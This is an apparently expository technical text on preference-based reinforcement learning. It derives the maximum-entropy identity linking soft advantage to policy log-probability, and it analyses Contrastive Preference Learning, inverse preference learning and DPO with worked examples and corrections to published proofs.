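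## Why the advantage equals the scaled log-probability of the policy

If raters judge by regret, a network trained on their comparisons approximates the optimal advantage, and an agent can act on its scores without further reinforcement learning. CPL goes one step further and drops the separate advantage network. It relies on maximum entropy control, in which the policy already contains the advantage:

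$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s).$$

This equality can't hold for an ordinary optimal policy. In a state with one best action, that policy gives every other action a probability of 0, so their log-probabilities are all minus infinity, whether the actions are slightly worse or disastrous. In maximum entropy control, the agent is also rewarded for acting unpredictably, so it takes every action sometimes and worse actions less often.

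### An agent that values randomness

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a policy in state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \pi(a|s).$$

The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action. With $n$ actions, its maximum is $\log n$, which occurs when all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, this maximum is about 0.69 for two actions and 1.61 for five.

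The maximum entropy objective adds this quantity, multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$, to the reward at every step:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right)\right].$$

The temperature sets how much reward the agent would give up for one unit of entropy. Raising it makes the actions more equally likely, and as it falls toward 0, the problem approaches ordinary control. The policy that maximizes this objective is the soft-optimal policy.

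The approach began as a way to predict people's decisions from recordings of their behaviour, in Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Real behaviour is imperfect, so usually no optimal policy reproduces its statistics, though many stochastic policies do. Of these, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes as little as possible beyond the recorded statistics. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied the idea to more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving, among other things. Hejna and colleagues credit the identity to this thesis.

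*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a more technical reason for the entropy term: the resulting soft-optimal policy changes smoothly with the reward. Without the term, an optimal policy typically uses one action per state, and a tiny change in the reward can switch it to a different action.

The bonus can also change which behavior is optimal. In the undiscounted grid where each step has a reward of $-1$, suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and that moving into the edge leaves the agent where it is. Every cell then has at least four actions that don't enter the goal. Choosing evenly among four actions earns a bonus of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ per step, which outweighs the reward of $-1$, so the optimal behavior is to wander forever. The soft-optimal policy resembles the ordinary optimal policy only if the temperature is low relative to the rewards.

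### Deriving the policy

The derivation considers one state at a time:

1. Define the soft action value as $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V^*(s')]$. This is the usual formula, except that $V^*$ now counts future entropy as well as future reward. In state $s$, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\right].$$

2. Define two new quantities:

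$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad p(a|s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha}.$$

The first definition makes $e^{V(s)/\alpha}$ equal to the sum of $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$ over all actions $a$, so the numbers $p(a|s)$ add up to 1 and $p$ is a valid policy.

3. Rearrange the definition of $p$ to get $Q^*(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha \log p(a|s)$, and substitute this into the expression from step 1. The result is

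$$V(s) - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)}.$$

4. The sum in this expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two are the same. The agent therefore does best by choosing $\pi = p$, and the value it achieves is $V(s)$.

So $V$ is the optimal soft value $V^*$, and $p$ is the soft-optimal policy:

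$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$. The left-hand side is the soft advantage, which proves the identity.

The formula for $V^*$ is a softened maximum. $V^*$ is always at least as large as the highest action value, and approaches it as $\alpha$ falls toward zero. Ziebart and colleagues, who set $\alpha$ to 1, point out that replacing the softened maximum with the ordinary one turns their procedure into value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies.

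### An example with three actions

Suppose the agent chooses one of three actions, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the task then ends, so the action values equal the rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, the exponentials of these values add up to 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11, and the soft value is $\log 11.11 = 2.41$.

| $Q^*$ | $e^{Q^*}$ | Probability | Soft advantage | Ordinary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0 |
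| 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | −1.41 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.090 | −2.41 | −2 |

The soft value is the sum of an average reward of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83. An agent that always took the best action would earn a reward of 2 but have zero entropy, so its total would be lower.

Each soft advantage here is 0.41 below the ordinary one, so the differences between actions are the same. The probabilities therefore show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. For any two actions in the same state,

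$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi^*(b|s)}.$$

If the temperature falls to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the soft advantages become −0.07, −1.07 and −2.07, which are closer to the ordinary advantages.

*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) uses the term "soft advantage" for a different quantity, $Q - \alpha \log \pi - V$, which has an average of 0 under the policy. For the soft-optimal policy, this quantity is 0 for every action, so it can't be used to compare actions.

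### Scores that correspond to a policy

Because $e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$ is a probability, the soft advantages in every state satisfy a normalization condition:

$$\sum_a e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} = 1.$$

In ordinary control, the corresponding condition is that the best action in each state scores 0.

A policy network satisfies the condition automatically because its probabilities add up to 1. A network that outputs advantages directly has to be constrained to satisfy it, which Hejna and colleagues note is intractable when actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot arm, because it requires integrating over every possible action.

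Normalization also removes the free constant that can make an agent move in loops when it treats learned scores as rewards. Adding 1.5 to each soft advantage in the example would make the exponentials sum to 4.48 instead of 1, so the scores would no longer correspond to any policy.

(An appendix by Hejna and colleagues gives the soft advantage in a task with one state and three actions as simply the reward. This is true only if the exponentials of the rewards, each divided by $\alpha$, already add up to 1. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 don't meet this condition.)

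The reverse is also true, as Hejna and colleagues prove: any function that satisfies the condition is the optimal soft advantage for some reward. Suppose $A$ is such a function. Then $\pi_A = e^{A/\alpha}$ is a policy, and $A = \alpha \log \pi_A$. Now use $A$ itself as the reward. An agent that follows a policy $\pi$ gains, on average, the following amount in each state it visits:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[\alpha \log \pi_A(a|s) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\right] = -\alpha \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_A).$$

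This is never positive, and it is 0 only if $\pi$ and $\pi_A$ agree in that state. The agent therefore does best by following $\pi_A$ everywhere, which gives every state a value of 0. The value of an action is then just its reward, $A(s,a)$, and since the state's value is 0, the action's advantage is also $A(s,a)$.

By the same argument, replacing the true reward with its optimal soft advantage preserves the soft-optimal policy. In the example, rewards of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 give the same three probabilities as rewards of 2, 1 and 0. This is a maximum entropy counterpart to Knox and colleagues' result about using the ordinary optimal advantage as a reward.

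Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function consistent if it is the optimal advantage function for some reward. CPL always learns a consistent one, however few comparisons it has, and they count this as a benefit. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because every policy that gives each action a positive probability has a consistent advantage function, even one that acts completely at random. The comparisons are the only evidence of whether the reward is the one the rater had in mind.

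### One policy, many rewards

Even a perfectly learned policy does not determine a unique reward. Cao and colleagues considered any policy with positive probabilities and any choice of a number $v(s)$ for each state. They proved that exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal and those numbers its values:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

Setting $v$ to 0 everywhere makes the reward equal to the soft advantage. Any other choice adds potential shaping, which leaves the policy unchanged.

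These rewards can differ enough to reverse the order of the actions. For example, three actions in a state might have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If every state has a value of 0, the most likely action has the highest reward, −0.41. If that action instead leads to a state with a value of 5, while the other two end the task, its reward is −0.41 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.91, the lowest of the three. The agent still takes it just as often because the next state is valuable. We therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether the agent favours an action for its immediate reward or for its consequences.

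Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A task with 12 states and 5 actions has 60 rewards. A policy gives only 48 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 12 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general states and actions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the family, but describes this as choosing a representative rather than resolving the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the soft-optimal policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

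The ambiguity does not matter for a method that only has to produce a policy, unless the environment changes, as when the odds improve in the lottery example.

### The gap between soft advantage and ordinary regret

Knox and colleagues' regret model uses the ordinary optimal advantage, but the identity holds for the soft advantage. The ordinary advantage is 0 for every optimal action. When there are two or more actions, the soft advantage is below 0 for every action, because the optimal maximum entropy policy gives none of them a probability of 1.

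How far an optimal action falls below 0 depends on the alternatives. With $\alpha = 1$, a clearly best action has a probability near 1 and a score near 0. An action that ties with one other for best has a probability near 1/2 and a score of $-\log 2 = -0.69$. If a rater compares one step of each kind, the soft model gives the tied action a probability of

$$\frac{e^{-\log 2}}{e^{-\log 2} + e^0} = \frac{0.5}{1.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

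of being preferred. Both actions have zero ordinary regret, so the ordinary regret model gives 1/2.

The grid contains many such ties. Suppose each step costs 10, without discounting, so that any detour is clearly bad at $\alpha = 1$.

| Step | Ordinary advantage | Soft-optimal probability | Soft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, right into the goal | 0 | about 1 | about 0 |
| C2, up to C3 | 0 | about 1/2 | −0.69 |
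| B2, right to C2 | 0 | about 2/3 | −0.41 |
| B2, up to B3 | 0 | about 1/3 | −1.10 |

Both moves from B2 are optimal, but the soft-optimal policy goes right twice as often. The entropy bonus makes moving right more valuable because two shortest routes lead from C2 to the goal and only one leads from B3. Lowering the temperature doesn't change this ratio. When the best actions offer different amounts of future entropy, the policy need not approach an even split among them as the temperature falls, although Belomestny and colleagues describe it as doing so.

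In a single decision with $n$ actions, the gap can't exceed $\alpha \log n$. The sum inside the softened maximum is at least as large as its largest term and at most $n$ times as large, so

$$\max_a Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; V^*(s) \;\le\; \max_a Q^*(s,a) + \alpha \log n.$$

For five actions, the soft advantage is therefore at most 1.61 below the ordinary one when $\alpha = 1$, and at most 0.16 below it when $\alpha = 0.1$. When future entropy also counts, the difference is at most $\alpha \log n / (1-\gamma)$, which is ten times the previous limit if $\gamma = 0.9$. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) gives the same limit for how much expected reward the soft-optimal policy gives up.

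Small gaps add up over a segment. Hejna and colleagues used segments of 64 steps in their robot-arm tasks. Suppose the agent always acts optimally, and every step of one segment has a two-way tie for the best action, while every step of another has a clearly best action. Even with $\alpha = 0.1$, the totals differ by 4.4 without discounting, so the soft model predicts that 99% of raters will prefer the second segment. The ordinary regret model still predicts an even split.

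Lowering the temperature further makes the policy almost deterministic. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an action with a soft advantage of −1 has a probability of $e^{-100}$, which a network would have to represent accurately.

The gap disappears when two segments have the same start and end states and the environment is deterministic. Each of the three shortest routes from B2 to the goal has a total soft advantage of $-\log 3$, so the soft model also predicts a tie between them. These conditions hold for complete answers to the same prompt, but not for most pairs of robot clips.

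If raters followed ordinary regret exactly, no policy could reproduce all their choices. The two best moves from C2 would each need the same probability as the best move from C3. Two equally likely moves from C2 can have a probability of at most 1/2 each, so the best move from C3 would also be limited to 1/2. At least half the probability at C3 would then go to moves that the raters consider much worse. A policy fitted to these choices might still favour the right actions, but Hejna and colleagues' proof that CPL recovers the optimal policy assumes that raters judge by soft advantage.

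These predictions follow from the definitions, not from observations of people. Knox and colleagues tested ordinary regret on human raters, while the simulated raters in Hejna and colleagues' robot tasks used the soft advantage, so neither set of experiments shows which version people follow. Hejna and colleagues apply the maximum entropy identity to Knox and colleagues' regret model, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) does the same. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), Cho, Ju and colleagues make the closest published criticism, which is that CPL treats regret and optimal advantage as equivalent. Their objection concerns how the agent behaves after the action, not the entropy bonus.

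### Continuous actions and reference policies

For continuous actions, $\pi^*(a|s)$ is a probability density, which can be greater than 1, so the soft advantage can be positive. If a robot's action follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at its peak is 3.99 and the soft advantage there is $1.38\alpha$. The score therefore no longer measures how far an action falls short of the best one.

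With continuous actions, the gap is also not limited by a finite number of actions. Suppose one step allows any movement within a range of width 1, another allows only a range of width 0.1, and all allowed movements are equally good. The densities are 1 and 10. With $\alpha = 1$, the soft model predicts that 91% of raters will prefer an allowed movement in the second step, even though neither involves any regret. The soft model therefore gives higher scores to segments that require precision. The scores also depend on the units. Measuring an angle in radians instead of degrees raises every log-density by 4.05, although this cancels when the segments are equally long.

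If a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\mu$ replaces the entropy bonus, the same derivation gives $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$, the form that *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies this version to language models but includes $\alpha \log \mu$ in $Q^*$, so $Q^* - V^*$ is still $\alpha \log \pi^*$.

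## Learning a policy directly from comparisons

If raters judge by regret, an engineer can either fit an advantage function to their comparisons and derive a policy from it, or fit a policy to the comparisons. CPL fits the policy directly, using the identity $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$. From here on, $A^*$ and $V^*$ are the soft versions, which account for entropy, unless noted otherwise.

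### Fitting an advantage function first

Hejna and colleagues call the first approach naive. The loss does not force the network's scores to meet the normalization condition for soft advantages, since adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

This does not harm an agent that takes the highest-scoring action, as Knox and colleagues recommend. When there are only a few actions, an engineer can also get a policy by exponentiating each action's score in a state and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores. With limited comparisons, however, this division can produce a policy that no longer fits them.

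Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and two states offer two actions each. Raters have only compared one action from the first state with one from the second, and they chose the first 73% of the time. A network can reproduce this by scoring these actions 1 and 0. It might score the other action in each state 0 and −1, respectively. The gap within each state is then 1, so dividing each exponentiated score by the total for its state gives both compared actions a probability of 0.73. Their log-probabilities are equal, so the policy predicts that raters would choose each action half the time. A policy fitted directly to the raters' answers would have matched the 73%, for example by giving the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.33.

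The remedy is to include the division in the network so that training accounts for it. A network that does this is already a policy network, so the separate advantage function is no longer needed.

### Inverse preference learning

An earlier method removed the reward network but kept the partial-return model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, fitted a $Q$ function to comparisons. The usual formula calculates $Q$ from the reward, and they rearranged it to calculate the reward from $Q$:

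$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

In the undiscounted grid with ordinary values, the step from C2 to C3 has $Q^* = -2$ and leads to a state worth −1, so its reward is −1. The step from C2 to B2 has $Q^* = -4$ and leads to a state worth −3, so its reward is also −1. For a fixed policy and a discount factor below 1, every $Q$ function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so a learner doesn't need separate networks for the two.

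The algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Calculate the reward that $Q$ and $V$ imply for each step of the compared segments. Adjust $Q$ so that the sums of these rewards make the raters' answers more probable.
2. Adjust $V$ towards the value of acting optimally according to the current $Q$. This step can also use stored transitions that no rater has seen.

The method then trains a policy to imitate the stored actions, with more weight on those whose $Q$ is high compared with $V$.

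The free constant is a problem here too. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to every reward raises every $Q$ value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, or $100c$ if $\gamma = 0.99$. The values can keep rising indefinitely, so Hejna and Sadigh added a penalty on the squares of the implied rewards. Removing the penalty lowered the score from 57.6 to 13.8 on one task in which a robot arm moves a can.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on eight datasets of simulated robot behaviour with human comparisons. On six of them, it did better than their own two-stage baseline or came within three points of it, and its results varied less between runs. Its networks were modestly smaller, with about 279,000 parameters instead of 348,000. The method still bootstraps, because each update of $Q$ uses an estimate of $V$ at the next state. Hejna and Sadigh also note that the implied reward and the policy both keep changing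 during training, which sometimes made learning less stable than with a fixed reward.

### The CPL loss

CPL needs neither the reward nor the values. In the regret model, a segment's score is the discounted sum of its optimal advantages. Replacing each advantage with the scaled log-probability of the action gives

$$u_\pi(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t).$$

If $\sigma^+$ is the segment that the rater chose and $\sigma^-$ the one the rater rejected, the CPL loss is

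$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum \log \text{logistic}\left(u_\pi(\sigma^+) - u_\pi(\sigma^-)\right),$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons. This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the policy's own log-probabilities as scores. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of comparisons from the dataset.
2. For every state in both segments, calculate the log-probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action.
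3. Discount these numbers, add them up and multiply by α to get the two scores.
4. Calculate the loss and adjust the policy network to reduce it.

The procedure never uses a reward, a value or the state that follows an action. The segments can come from any policy, so old recordings are as usable as new ones. The main drawback is memory use, because the computer has to process both whole segments at once. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation when segments are long.

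*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* acknowledges that a two-stage method can reach an equivalent policy, but uses CPL to avoid the practical difficulties of reinforcement learning.

### What one update does

Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy assigns to the rater's actual choice. For one comparison, training moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = \alpha(1-p)\left[\sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

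The first sum makes the actions in the chosen segment more likely, and the second makes those in the rejected segment less likely. The factor $1-p$ makes the update large when the policy predicts the wrong choice and small when it predicts the right one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found the same form of gradient for language models, and found that the model's output could degenerate without the weighting factor.

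Suppose a policy for the grid stores one adjustable number for each of the five actions in each cell, and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. All the numbers start at 0, so every action has a probability of 0.2. A rater prefers a segment that goes right from B2 to C2 and then up to C3 over one that goes left from C2 to B2 and then down to B1. Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

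Both segments have the same score at first, so $p = 0.5$. Consider the number for moving right in B2. The gradient of an action's log-probability is 1 minus its probability for its own number, and minus the probability of the other action for any other number. Moving right is the first action of the chosen segment, which contributes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The rejected segment moves down from B2 in its second step, which contributes −0.9 × (−0.2) = 0.18. The total is 0.98, and multiplying by $1 - p$ gives 0.49. With a step size of 1, the number therefore rises from 0 to 0.49. The same calculation for the other actions gives these probabilities:

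| Cell | Action | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Right (chosen segment) | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| B2 | Down (rejected segment) | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B2 | Each of the others | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| C2 | Up (chosen segment) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C2 | Left (rejected segment) | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| C2 | Each of the others | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The policy now gives the rater's choice a probability of 86%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.15. If the same comparison came up again, its weight would be 0.14 instead of 0.5. Moving up from B2 is also optimal, but it became slightly less likely because it appeared in neither segment and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

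### Recovering the optimal policy

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the soft-optimal policy if the policy network can represent it and CPL has unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model with soft advantages.

The proof starts from the fact that the best-fitting policy must predict the right probability for every pair of segments. The KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the predictions is then zero. The paper's main text describes this as a loss of zero, but the cross-entropy loss stays above zero because raters make errors. The proof then takes a pair of segments and sums over every possible last action of one of them. Because the exponentiated advantages in a state add up to 1, this removes the last step, and repeating it removes the others one by one.

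The argument assumes no discounting. With discounting, the last advantage in a segment of $k$ steps carries a factor of $\gamma^{k-1}$, and the exponentials of discounted advantages don't add up to 1. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, a discount of 0.9 makes the sum 1.09. The sum also depends on the policy, so it doesn't necessarily cancel between the learned advantages and the true ones.

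The theorem is still true, and a shorter proof covers both cases:

1. Let $\hat A = \alpha \log \hat\pi$ be the advantage that the learned policy implies. Take two segments that are identical except for their last action, which is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other, both in state $s$.
2. The scores of the shared steps cancel. As the predictions are correct, the remaining differences must match:

$$\gamma^{k-1}\left[\hat A(s,a) - \hat A(s,b)\right] = \gamma^{k-1}\left[A^*(s,a) - A^*(s,b)\right].$$

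3. Divide by $\gamma^{k-1}$. The error $\hat A(s,a) - A^*(s,a)$ is then the same for every action in $s$, so it depends on the state alone. Call it $\delta(s)$.
4. Both sets of advantages satisfy the normalization condition, so

$$1 = \sum_a e^{\hat A(s,a)/\alpha} = e^{\delta(s)/\alpha} \sum_a e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} = e^{\delta(s)/\alpha}.$$

Therefore $\delta(s) = 0$, and the learned policy is the soft-optimal one.

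Some states, such as a starting position the agent can't return to, can never come last in a segment of a given length. Their advantages can be found by working backwards. Once the advantages in all possible last states are known, comparisons between segments that diverge one step earlier determine the advantages in the states before them, and so on.

Only the fourth step of the proof requires a normalized policy. The first three steps also hold for an unconstrained advantage network, so with unlimited data such a network would still rank the actions in each state correctly.

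Comparisons within a state are enough to identify optimal actions. If raters followed ordinary regret instead of the soft version, comparisons of segments that differ only in their last action would lead to a policy proportional to $e^{A^*/\alpha}$, where $A^*$ is the ordinary advantage. This policy's most likely actions are optimal, although it isn't the soft-optimal policy. The contradictions that ordinary regret creates for CPL come from comparisons between different states.

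The learner also has to use the right α and γ. Suppose raters discount by 0.99 per step and the learner applies no discounting. In a 64-step segment, the raters give the last action only 0.53 times the weight that the learner gives it, so the learner underestimates how much that action matters. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that people's discount factors would be hard to determine in practice.

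### Is the problem convex?

Hejna and colleagues also describe CPL's objective as convex. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two candidate solutions is also a candidate, and its loss is no higher than the average of theirs. Training therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, because the difference between two scores is a weighted sum of log-probabilities and the negative logarithm of the logistic function is convex. But the set of log-probabilities that correspond to policies is not convex. For example, suppose a state has two actions, and one policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the log-probabilities gives each action a probability of 0.3. These add up to 0.6 rather than 1, so the average isn't a policy. The appendix argues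 that the constraint is convex because the exponential function is, but this only shows that the set of log-probabilities whose probabilities add up to at most 1 is convex.

A small dataset is enough to produce a bad local minimum. Suppose state $s$ offers actions $a$ and $b$, and an agent that has finished its task has only one action, whose log-probability is therefore always 0. With $\alpha = 1$, raters judge five pairs of single steps. They prefer the finished agent's step to $a$ three times and to $b$ twice. If $q$ is the probability of $a$, the loss is

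$$3 \log(1+q) + 2 \log(2-q).$$

The lowest loss is 1.39, at $q = 0$. But the loss peaks at $q = 0.8$ and then falls to 2.08 at $q = 1$, so a policy that starts with $q$ above 0.8 moves towards $q = 1$ instead of $q = 0$.

Hejna and colleagues' conclusion does hold if each compared state also has an unseen action. The unseen action can take any leftover probability, so the probabilities of the compared actions only have to add up to less than 1. In the example, a third action in $s$ would let the loss fall to zero, because it could take all the probability from the two actions that raters judged.

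The error makes little difference to training in practice, because the loss isn't convex in the parameters of a neural network policy anyway. The recovery theorem also doesn't depend on convexity.

### If raters judge by partial return

Suppose raters compare single actions in the same state and follow the partial-return model. Their answers then depend only on the immediate rewards, and CPL fits them with

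$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{r(s,b)/\alpha}}.$$

This is the soft-optimal policy for an agent with a discount factor of 0, so CPL now learns a policy that ignores later rewards. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 three steps later, the first step of waiting has a reward of 0, so with $\alpha = 1$ CPL would take the immediate reward 73% of the time. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent has no other choices to make, the soft-optimal policy takes it only 39% of the time. In the grid, every move has a reward of $-1$, so CPL would learn to move at random.

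A two-stage method could do better with the same comparisons by first learning the immediate rewards, apart from the free constant, and then planning ahead with the engineer's choice of discount factor. CPL has no later stage that could account for the consequences the raters left out.

For longer segments, one can write the partial return in terms of the soft-optimal policy:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t r_t = u_{\pi^*}(\sigma) + V^*(s_0) - \gamma^k V^*(s_k) + \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t\, \text{luck}_t.$$

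Luck is again how much better a step turned out than its action does on average. The first term on the right is CPL's score, so the soft-optimal policy predicts partial-return judgements correctly if the other terms are equal for both segments. They are equal when both segments start in the same state and finish the task, and nothing is random. The two preference models agree under these same conditions, so CPL then works whichever model the raters follow.

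When raters judge by partial return, luck can distort the policy CPL learns. Suppose a 2-dollar lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 3,000 dollars, so buying gains 1 dollar on average. Raters will nearly always prefer a winner to someone who didn't buy, but they will prefer a loser only 12% of the time. Nearly all buyers lose, so overall raters choose the buyer about 12% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, CPL would buy with a probability of 0.12, however many comparisons it learned from, while the soft-optimal policy buys with a probability of 0.73.

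### Contrastive learning and rankings

"Contrastive" in CPL's name refers to methods that learn by telling good examples from bad ones. Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced one such method, noise-contrastive estimation, in 2010. It fits a statistical model by training it to distinguish real data from artificial noise. Hejna and colleagues present CPL's loss as an instance of this method, with the chosen segment as the real example and the rejected one as the noise.

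CPL and noise-contrastive estimation have the same logistic form. But in noise-contrastive estimation, the engineer generates the noise from a known distribution, which lets the method estimate the constant that makes the model's probabilities add up to 1. In CPL, the rejected segments come from recorded behaviour whose distribution isn't known, and the policy is already normalized. The guarantee that CPL finds the right policy therefore depends on the assumption about raters, not on the theory of noise-contrastive estimation.

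The same approach extends to rankings. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of $K$ segments as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best segment, then the best of those left, and so on. With the segments numbered from best to worst, and CPL's scores in place of the sums of advantages, the probability of a ranking is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{u_\pi(\sigma_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{u_\pi(\sigma_j)}}.$$

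For three segments with scores of −1, −2 and −3, the probability of choosing the best one first is 0.665, and the probability of then choosing the second-best is 0.731, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49. With two segments, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability. Each of its terms has the form of InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss that compares one good example with several bad ones. In some of their robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues had labels that amounted to a full ranking, but they split it into all its pairs and used the ordinary loss.

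### Direct preference optimization as the one-step case

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published a few months before CPL, is a common way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt. The prompt is the state $s$, and each complete answer is a single action. Training starts from an existing language model, the reference policy $\mu$, and a penalty discourages moving far from it.

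With this penalty, the soft advantage is $\alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$. Substituting it into the regret model for one-step segments that share a start state gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log \text{logistic}\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\mu(a^+|s)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\mu(a^-|s)}\right).$$

DPO's inventors started from rewards instead. The optimal policy under the penalty is proportional to $\mu(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}$, so the reward of an answer is

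$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} + \alpha \log Z(s),$$

where $Z(s)$ is the sum that normalizes the policy. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers. The term $\alpha \log Z(s)$ is the soft value of the prompt, which is why the two derivations agree. Hejna and Sadigh showed that inverse preference learning also reduces to DPO in this setting. DPO's success with language models is therefore no evidence for one model of human judgement over the other.

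### Several steps with a reference policy

For longer segments, the same substitution gives the loss that Hejna and colleagues describe as essentially a multi-step version of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum \log \text{logistic}\left(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)} - \alpha \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}\right).$$

A segment now scores highly if its actions are more likely under the policy than under the reference. With $\alpha = 1$, an action whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 scores 0.69, while one that has stayed at 0.5 scores 0. If training starts from the reference policy, every segment scores 0 at first, so each segment in a comparison has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred.

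This version assumes instead that raters measure decisions against an optimal policy that stays close to the reference. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this might describe people who see a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine anything much better. They offer no evidence that people judge this way. Their simulated raters used the soft advantage without a reference policy, though the loss still worked in many of their tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* also uses this loss to learn from comparisons.

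The loss can also be derived from summed rewards, under the conditions that made CPL work for partial-return raters. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat each token of an answer as a separate action. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet those conditions, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Without discounting, the loss is then identical to DPO's, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

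A model trained on judgements of whole answers therefore also has a score for each token. Rafailov and colleagues examined these scores by taking a summary of a post about a job offer and changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The trained model gave low scores to the wrong words, while the scores of most other words stayed similar. They present this as a qualitative sign that the model can identify which parts of an answer matter.

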